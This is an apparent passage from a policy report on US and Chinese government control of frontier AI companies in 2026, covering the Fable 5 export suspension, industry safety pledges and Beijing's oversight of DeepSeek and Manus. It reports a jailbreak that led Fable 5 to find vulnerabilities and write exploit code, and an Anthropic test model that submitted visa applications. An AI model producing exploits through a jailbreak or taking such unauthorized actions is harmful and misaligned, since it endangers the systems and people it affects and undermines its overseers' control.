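On June 5, Trump signed a memorandum directing the national security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models "broadly available" to agency staff. The NSA therefore both decides which models the government should examine and has instructions to get the best ones into use. This combination worried Dean Ball of OpenAI, who warned that intelligence agencies might restrict access to frontier models.

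### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On June 9, Anthropic released Fable 5 for general use and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of organizations for defensive cybersecurity. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon researchers then found a jailbreak, a way of getting past a model's safeguards. Their prompts led Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the vulnerability.

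At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department. The letter required a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model inside or outside the United States. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone.

Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the government's letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had described the evidence only verbally. Anthropic complied but disagreed, arguing that holding every developer to this standard would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

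Anthropic spent the next two and a half weeks negotiating with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick and other officials. It trained a new classifier that it says blocks the Amazon technique more than 99 percent of the time, but also blocks harmless programming requests more often. On June 26, in a letter quoted by Tech Policy Press, the Commerce Department let Anthropic provide Mythos 5 to organizations on an approved list, including their foreign employees, and to Anthropic's own foreign employees. On June 30 the department lifted the controls on both models, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

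Anthropic said it was still coordinating with the government on giving Mythos 5 to more organizations, so officials apparently kept some influence over who got the model after their legal restriction ended. Lutnick, a cabinet secretary, wrote on X that his department had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5" (Gold, 2026, *White House lifts export control on Anthropic*). His post came four weeks after an order that disclaimed any licensing of new models.

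### Disputed evidence and doubtful authority

Anthropic, whose product was at stake, says the jailbreak was minor. It says all eight of the other models it tested could reproduce the exploit from Amazon's report, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If so, withdrawing Fable 5 kept very little from attackers. Anthropic also says that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

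It is unclear what analysis the government did before it acted. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, would not confirm or deny this at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the department had evaluated the risks itself, and he named CAISI as the office responsible for such work. That is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's account, in which CAISI approved of the safeguards that were in place when the letter arrived. Kessler also said that this kind of letter, unlike a license, did not need approval from the State, Defense and Energy departments.

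Centre Law Group's *Two Export-Control Readings of the Fable 5 Suspension* makes a reasonable case that if officials believed a jailbreak could give foreigners dangerous hacking abilities, the cautious course was to stop access first and settle the technical questions later. This argument justifies the first few days of the suspension better than the third week.

The legal basis was also questionable. The department used an "is informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it needs a license to export something. The letter covered nearly all foreigners, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that one regulation cited in the letter concerns military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China.

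The department also had to treat using the model as an export. Giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable 5 users receive only its answers, not its weights or code, and in 2016 the same bureau said that potential access to a technology was not enough to count as an export. The department's argument is stronger for any foreign employees of Anthropic who work directly with the weights.

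The government could answer that foreign developers can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which means asking it huge numbers of questions and training their own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself warned that DeepSeek and others do this. But the export rules exempt ordinary compiled software from this kind of control, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the original code from it. A Biden-era rule would have created an export category for model weights, but Trump's Commerce Department rescinded it in May 2025.

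A company called Legion Legaltech sued over the restrictions on June 23. The department lifted them a week later, so a judge may never decide whether they were lawful.

Anthropic could not safely ignore the letter, because willfully violating export controls is a federal crime. Realistically, it could either negotiate or sue, and both models would stay off in the meantime. A lawsuit might have lasted much longer than 19 days. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and a long fight over its best models would have worried investors.

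### The price of getting the models back

On the day the controls ended, Anthropic promised the government more early access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security. It said it would assign technical staff to work alongside the government's testers, give the testers computing power, and report serious jailbreaks quickly. In a letter that day, Lutnick said the company had agreed to work with the government on "protocols and standards" for future models (Ghaffary and Eastland, *US govt lifts export restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI model*).

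Anthropic said these commitments built on nearly two years of joint testing and could become the basis for rules covering the whole industry. That may well be true, but the timing strongly suggests the company also wanted to avoid another letter. The commitments are better evidence of a company building ties in response to government pressure than its earlier defense contracts are. But the pressure was about the release of two models, and nobody was threatening to seize the company.

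Anthropic's ties to the US government did not prevent the restrictions. The company had worked with officials since April on the approach that became the June order, and the government had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. Those contacts may have helped the two sides settle within weeks. In *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, Bove (2026) called the settlement a "fragile truce".

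OpenAI was on much better terms with the Pentagon than Anthropic was, but the White House restrained it too. In late June, the White House asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 model to a few partners that the administration approved. OpenAI had good reason to treat the request as an order, because it had just seen Anthropic lose two products in one evening. It agreed, but objected that such a process should not become "the long-term default".

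In July a congressman asked Kessler whether the government could make the next developer come forward voluntarily. Kessler replied that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they did not follow the June order's pathway. A company can still decline the 30-day review without breaking any rule, but it risks a letter like the one Anthropic received.

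### The accord of September 29

Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX, which owns xAI, signed Trump's accord. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) reports that Amodei, Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg were among the executives who met the president.

The Czech news site iDNES.cz (2026) lists four commitments in the accord. Each company promises to set up strong controls to monitor what its AI can do, create internal teams for this, work with independent outside auditors, and form an independent committee to oversee the teams. None gives the government a say over a release. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and praised self-regulation.

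A company could legally have refused to sign, but refusing would have harmed it politically. The harm would presumably have been greater for Anthropic, which was fighting the administration in court, than for Google. Signing did the companies less harm, because they hire the auditors themselves. Public companies also choose their own financial auditors, but the law requires those audits and punishes executives who falsify the accounts.

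On December 3 the White House and the companies agreed on dates, which CNA reported:

- By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form an internal team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for internal controls. The controls should ensure that models do not get into computer systems "in unexpected ways".
- By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum standards for those controls in place. They will also "aim" to have an independent board committee meet by then to review compliance.

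The dates will make it easier to see whether a company has kept its word, but CNA's report mentions no penalty for missing one. A company that admitted it was late would probably face only Trump's displeasure, though one that falsely claimed to have complied might face legal trouble for misleading investors or consumers.

### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. It reports to him and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles (Associated Press, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026). It adopted its charter on October 15, starting a 120-day period for deciding how the government should handle AI (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026). Counting from that day, the period ends on February 12, 2027.

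At its first meeting, the force commissioned a report from the president's science advisers on cybersecurity, biological risks, and the control of AI models, but did not discuss new laws or rules. But its leaders had warned AI companies that week that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". The first incident the force dealt with involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications.

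Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who calls Anthropic a supply-chain risk, is building the system companies will use to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Anthropic can refuse to tell him anything until reporting becomes mandatory. But the Fable 5 episode began when the government learned of another company's findings, so a developer has good reason to report a problem before a partner or competitor does.

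The Justice Department created a separate Super Intelligence Task Force on November 5. According to Engadget's *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), it will work with Clayton and try to stop foreign governments, criminal organizations and fraudsters from compromising American AI. Most of this work protects AI companies, but the task force's remit also includes companies engaged in fraud. It could therefore investigate an AI developer that deceived its customers, and the developer could not opt out as it could with a voluntary framework.

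### Early takeover or unenforced self-regulation

The Cairo Review argued in June that soft nationalization was "already underway", and expected the government to gain power more through improvised responses to crises than through legislation. Events that summer fit this fairly well. For 19 days the government had the final say over who could use two of Anthropic's models, and OpenAI accepted limits on one of its own without a public legal order. The government temporarily took over release decisions, but gained no control over how the companies trained their models or ran their businesses.

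Events in the autumn better fit the opposite interpretation, that the companies are regulating themselves voluntarily. Trump had already narrowed the June order after industry leaders complained. The accord relies on auditors the companies hire, and the Super Intelligence Force began work without proposing a rule. Kessler told Congress he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". By early December the government had created no new binding power over releases, although The Cairo Review had expected the Fable 5 dispute to strengthen the case for one.

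Both interpretations are partly right, because the government has weak routine oversight and strong emergency powers. A developer can release a dangerous model if nobody in Washington notices the danger in time, and it can lose a fairly safe one if an official becomes alarmed. Companies therefore have an incentive to keep officials calm, which is related to making models safe but not the same.

### What the new Congress could change

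Engadget expects the new Democratic majorities to investigate the AI companies' dealings with the administration. The letter to Anthropic is an obvious subject, and a Democratic-led committee could demand to see the analysis behind it. At the July hearing, Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government increasingly makes major policy through private letters to individual companies. Keith Self, a Republican, asked whether Congress should scrutinize the bureau's policies before giving it more money for enforcement.

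Passing a new law would be harder. H.R. 6356, which would require certain AI models to be evaluated before deployment, will lapse in January unless the current Congress passes it, and Trump could veto a successor bill. The Congressional Research Service describes the basic choice as whether to keep relying on voluntary cooperation or to require tests before release.

A law could protect companies as well as restrain them. In its June 12 statement, Anthropic said the government should be able to block unsafe releases under a process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Under such a law, a company could no longer refuse testing, and it could lose the right to release a model that failed the tests. But Congress could also require officials to give written reasons for blocking a release and let the company appeal.

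## State direction of AI companies in China

The Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, licenses AI services for the domestic market and can order a product withdrawn without going to court, according to *China is investigating the AI labs Anthropic named* (Stan, 2026). The Chinese state therefore already has much of the power over domestic releases that a takeover would give it, though the leading developers are still private companies. It has less need for doubtful legal readings like the one of export law that the US Commerce Department relied on in June 2026 to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

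### Everyday tools of control

The Cairo Review calls this arrangement "state steering". Besides licensing, officials can use cybersecurity reviews, data rules and informal instructions. The Communist Party also has organizations inside private companies. At ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, the secretary of the party committee was also editor-in-chief, according to the corporate-data company Sayari (2026).

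The state also buys and supplies computing power. It has pushed its largest state-owned companies to invest in computing, and its current five-year plan calls for the government to buy computing services and monitor capacity nationwide. A developer short of chips therefore has a reason to follow official priorities even without an order. Information Age's *China restricts travel of AI experts amid tech war* reports that President Trump said Beijing broadly refused to let Chinese companies buy Nvidia's H200 chips because "they want to develop their own". If he is right, officials held back private developers to help Chinese chipmakers.

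China has quickly tightened its travel controls. By May 2026, some founders, researchers and executives at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, needed official approval to go abroad, according to unnamed sources in The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. China had long applied such restrictions to nuclear scientists and the heads of state-owned companies. In September, it extended the requirement to the spouses and children of some executives, according to InternetUA's *Побоюються витоку технологій. Влада Китаю обмежує виїзд із країни фахівцям* (2026), a Ukrainian article that relays Bloomberg's reporting.

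Officials have published some of the rules on travel curbs, but not a list of the people affected. Since September 15, they have been able to bar citizens from leaving if they consider them a danger to China's "industrial or technological security", according to The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026).

### ByteDance's golden share

On April 30, 2021, a state-owned company bought 1 percent of Beijing ByteDance Technology, ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary. Its three owners were a fund controlled by the internet regulator, the national broadcaster and the investment arm of Beijing's city government, according to BNN Bloomberg (2021). They paid 2 million yuan, or about $309,000, as KrASIA's *Chinese government builds stake in unit of TikTok-owner ByteDance* found in public records. At that price the whole subsidiary would have been worth

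2 million yuan ÷ 0.01 = 200 million yuan,

or about $31 million, which was tiny for the main domestic unit of such a large internet company. The payment looks more like a formality than an investment.

The 1 percent stake gave the state the right to appoint one of the subsidiary's three directors, and it chose Wu Shugang, an official from the internet regulator. The other two directors could outvote him, but they had reason to be cautious about doing so because the regulator could order the company's apps withdrawn.

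Wu's effect on the company is harder to establish. The subsidiary took the name of Douyin, ByteDance's Chinese video app, in early 2022. Sayari suggests the change may have been meant to obscure the company's links to the state, but a company might also rename itself after its best-known product. The Financial Times reported that Wu had a say over business strategy, according to The China Project's *TikTok is mostly owned by Americans*. That is more significant than a new name, but it doesn't show that he changed any particular decision.

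In 2023, an American lawmaker asked TikTok's chief executive, Shou Zi Chew, about the golden share, and he said the Communist Party had no voting rights in ByteDance (Business Insider). This was narrowly defensible because the state's stake was in the Chinese subsidiary, and ByteDance had kept the state out of the holding company that includes TikTok.

Beijing also gained influence over TikTok through export controls. In 2020, after Trump threatened to ban the app unless its parent company sold the American business, China added algorithms to its list of controlled exports. The government could then obstruct a sale of TikTok's technology without a seat on the parent company's board.

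### Manus and the sale of AI abroad

Manus, a company that makes an AI agent for tasks such as programming and market research, began in China and moved to Singapore in July 2025. That December, Meta announced it would buy Manus for about $2 billion. China's main planning agency opened a security review the next month, according to *China Nixes Meta-Manus Tie-Up*. On April 27, 2026, the agency prohibited the purchase in a one-line statement and told the parties to withdraw (ABC News' *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus*).

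Meta had already begun putting Manus's technology into its own products. The Financial Times reported that Chinese authorities had barred two of Manus's co-founders from leaving the country during the investigation, which gave officials leverage over the company despite its Singapore address. In *The Meta-Manus deal*, the Beijing lawyer Zhou (2026) writes that the block on the deal was probably the first publicly reported ban on a foreign purchase of a Chinese AI company under rules that took effect in 2021.

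On October 16, 2026, the government moved to make such controls more systematic by proposing to add 40 technologies, 23 of them related to AI, to its export list. The proposal would ban the export of 14 and require a license for the other 26. Exporters had to start registering immediately, before the rules were final. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026), the duty to register also applies when a foreign entity would gain control of a listed technology, which is roughly what happened with Manus.

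China's draft export curbs cover the core technology of models trained on "important data", a broad term for information whose leak might endanger national security or public safety. To be covered, a model must also have at least 2 trillion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) or rank among the world's top ten on measures such as performance and usage, according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). The Commerce Ministry said it wanted to prevent misuse against critical infrastructure and government systems.

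The draft exempts technology already public through open-source release. It would also let foreigners use a restricted model over the internet, according to an account linked to state television and quoted in The Business Times' *DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval to deploy models overseas, state media says* (2026). The Chinese proposal is milder in that respect than the American action against Fable 5, which treated foreigners' use of the model as an export.

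### What officials have required of DeepSeek

DeepSeek, whose free model startled American investors in early 2025, took no outside money until June 2026, when it raised more than $7.4 billion at a valuation above $50 billion. Its founder, Liang Wenfeng, made most investors put their money into a partnership he manages, according to Mint's *DeepSeek becomes China’s most valuable AI startup after over $7.4 billion fundraise*. Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, invested but received no voting rights.

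A state AI fund invested about $150 million directly in DeepSeek and reportedly got better terms, with voting rights and no duty to hold its stake for five years. Reuters could not verify the report of these terms, according to stol.it's *DeepSeek sammelt bei erster Finanzierungsrunde Milliarden ein*. If the fund bought ordinary shares at the reported valuation, it owns about 0.3 percent of the company. The newsletter CIW's *DeepSeek gave Beijing the only outside vote* also mentions a "seat", but its detailed account describes votes and doesn't establish that the fund can appoint a director. Liang controls more than 80 percent of the company, so the fund cannot outvote him.

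The fund had once planned to lead the investment round, and Mint's report doesn't explain who reduced its role. Liang may have given the fund votes as political insurance, or officials may have insisted on them. More state money followed in October. Registry records list the state-owned telephone companies China Mobile and China Telecom among the investors in a second partnership, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026). If that partnership follows the June model, the two companies have no direct votes in DeepSeek.

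Having a state shareholder did not protect a company from investigation. In September, Anthropic reported that seven Chinese companies had been collecting Claude's answers to train their own models. It said DeepSeek had more than 12.1 million exchanges with Claude in 14 days in July, including requests from DeepSeek's own users. China's internet regulator summoned all seven companies, then sent officials to the offices of DeepSeek and Moonshot, another developer, to interview executives and staff (The Standard's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI face Beijing's probe over potential data leaks*).

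All accounts of the investigation come from one report in The Information, and the regulator had not decided on a penalty by September 22. Anthropic attributed more than 151 million exchanges to Alibaba, far more than to DeepSeek or Moonshot, but the regulator did not concentrate on Alibaba. This suggests the regulator was less concerned about Chinese companies copying an American model than about Chinese users' secrets reaching an American company.

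In October DeepSeek completed the new export registration and the procedures for releasing its models openly and authorizing their use abroad, according to the account linked to state television. By then officials had required DeepSeek's staff to seek permission to travel, questioned its managers about data and put its exports through a state procedure. None of these measures set the company's research agenda. DeepSeek has helped Huawei and other chipmakers adapt their products to run powerful models. This suits the government's aim of self-sufficiency, but American chip restrictions gave DeepSeek a commercial reason to do it anyway.

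### Whether Beijing needs to nationalize

The Cairo Review argues that these tools leave Beijing with little reason to seize an AI company. The state can get most of what it wants while the company keeps its customers, investors and ability to experiment. Chinese policy documents promise support for private firms, better pay for talent and easier movement between companies and research institutes, which suggests that officials know heavy control could do harm.

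According to the article, Beijing might go further if an indispensable company resisted instructions, a model caused a serious cyber or biological incident, or officials objected to a company moving its computing or ownership abroad. A conflict over Taiwan could have the same effect, as could an American breakthrough that left China dependent on private firms with different priorities. Even then, according to the article, Beijing would probably tighten licensing, require government access, and control computing supplies before formally expropriating a company.

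The treatment of Manus and DeepSeek fits this argument, but two companies in one year can't show what Beijing would do in an emergency. Government control over travel, computing supplies and licenses also makes nationalization easier, because it lowers the risk that a company's staff or owners would resist.

It is reasonable to fear that travel limits will drive away researchers, though most of the evidence is indirect. Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that China had done well at bringing talent home but that these returns might now be "one way journeys". Ambitious engineers could decide to leave earlier or stay abroad after studying, but there are no good figures yet on how many have done so.

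CIW reports that one important DeepSeek researcher left to lead Xiaomi's AI division and another joined ByteDance for much higher pay. It attributes DeepSeek's June fundraising mainly to Liang's need to put a value on employees' stock options. An exit ban can't stop researchers from moving to a competitor within China, and a state laboratory with lower salaries would presumably lose more of them. Officials could prevent this by combining all the developers, as they do in the fictional AI 2027 scenario, but that would end the competition that has helped Chinese AI improve.

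State pressure has not deterred investors. The Russian article *DeepSeek привлекла $15 млрд на фоне ограничений США на использование её ИИ* (2026) reports that DeepSeek raised about $15 billion in October, and Manus more than $500 million. But investors can benefit from state favor even when researchers dislike state control.

### Evidence of military ties

The Cairo Review also claims there is "no evidence" that Chinese AI laboratories are deeply involved in the country's military-industrial complex. That is too strong if it means there is nothing to examine. In June 2025 a senior American official told Reuters that DeepSeek was helping China's military and intelligence services, and that procurement records for the army and its suppliers mentioned the company more than 150 times. Reuters could not verify the records, and the official was unnamed and worked for a rival government. DeepSeek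 also publishes its model weights, so an army unit can use them without the company's help or knowledge.

Anthropic said in its September report that DeepSeek had relayed requests from engineers building a case-management system for a city police force, including data for comparing a person's movements with police records. It said Moonshot had relayed requests involving footage from hundreds of cameras in Chengdu, some of them near army facilities (Asianet Newsable's *DeepSeek, Moonshot Reportedly Face China Scrutiny Over Anthropic Claims*).

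These examples are fairly good evidence that people doing police work used Chinese models, although Anthropic competes with the companies it accused. They are weak evidence of military ties, because a camera's location near a barracks doesn't show who was analyzing its footage, and a customer's request doesn't show that DeepSeek or Moonshot had an agreement with the army.

The Chinese government's conduct suggests it takes military use of AI seriously. The regulator reportedly feared that military information had reached Anthropic. The October draft would ban exports of core technology for AI agents that serve national defense, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls*. Officials evidently expect such agents to exist, but the draft doesn't specify who would build them.

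American developers' military ties are much better documented than Chinese developers', because the American companies and the Pentagon have announced contracts and fought over them in public. China's armed forces disclose less, so a lack of public contracts is only modest evidence that none exist. The Cairo Review may be right that DeepSeek has no equivalent of the engineers Anthropic reportedly has inside the NSA, but outsiders would have trouble finding out if it did.

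### How each side's precautions look to the other

Chinese analysts can point to a former NSA director on OpenAI's board, AI models on the Pentagon's classified networks and American executives who compare advanced AI to nuclear weapons. Nvidia's Jensen Huang rejects that comparison because his company's chips also run video games and medical imaging, and he says he "doesn't advocate atomic bombs to anybody". Huang has a financial interest in selling chips, but comparing AI to nuclear weapons does make it easier for Beijing to see a commercial product as a weapon.

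A Chinese state fund has voting rights in DeepSeek, and AI engineers face travel controls once reserved for people such as nuclear scientists. Beijing may be trying to stop Meta and other American companies from hiring these engineers, but the controls would also be useful if it were preparing a secret military project. Washington's October order to remove DeepSeek from federal civilian agencies could likewise be an ordinary precaution against data leaks or part of an effort to hold back Chinese AI.

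The Cairo Review calls both interpretations incomplete. The Chinese interpretation is better supported on military use than on state control, since Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms and then sued it. The reverse is true of the American interpretation. An official who overlooks this difference could easily conclude that the other country has already begun a state weapons project and that his own must do the same.

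OpenAI's Chris Lehane has suggested an international body for AI, modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could include China. The US and Chinese governments took a smaller step in September 2026, when they set up a consultation framework and a crisis line for advanced AI, according to The News International's *China proposes tighter AI export controls amid US rivalry*. A call on that line could help persuade Beijing that an escaped American model was an accident rather than an attack. It would do less to settle whether DeepSeek works for the Chinese army, because neither government would have much reason to believe assurances it couldn't check.
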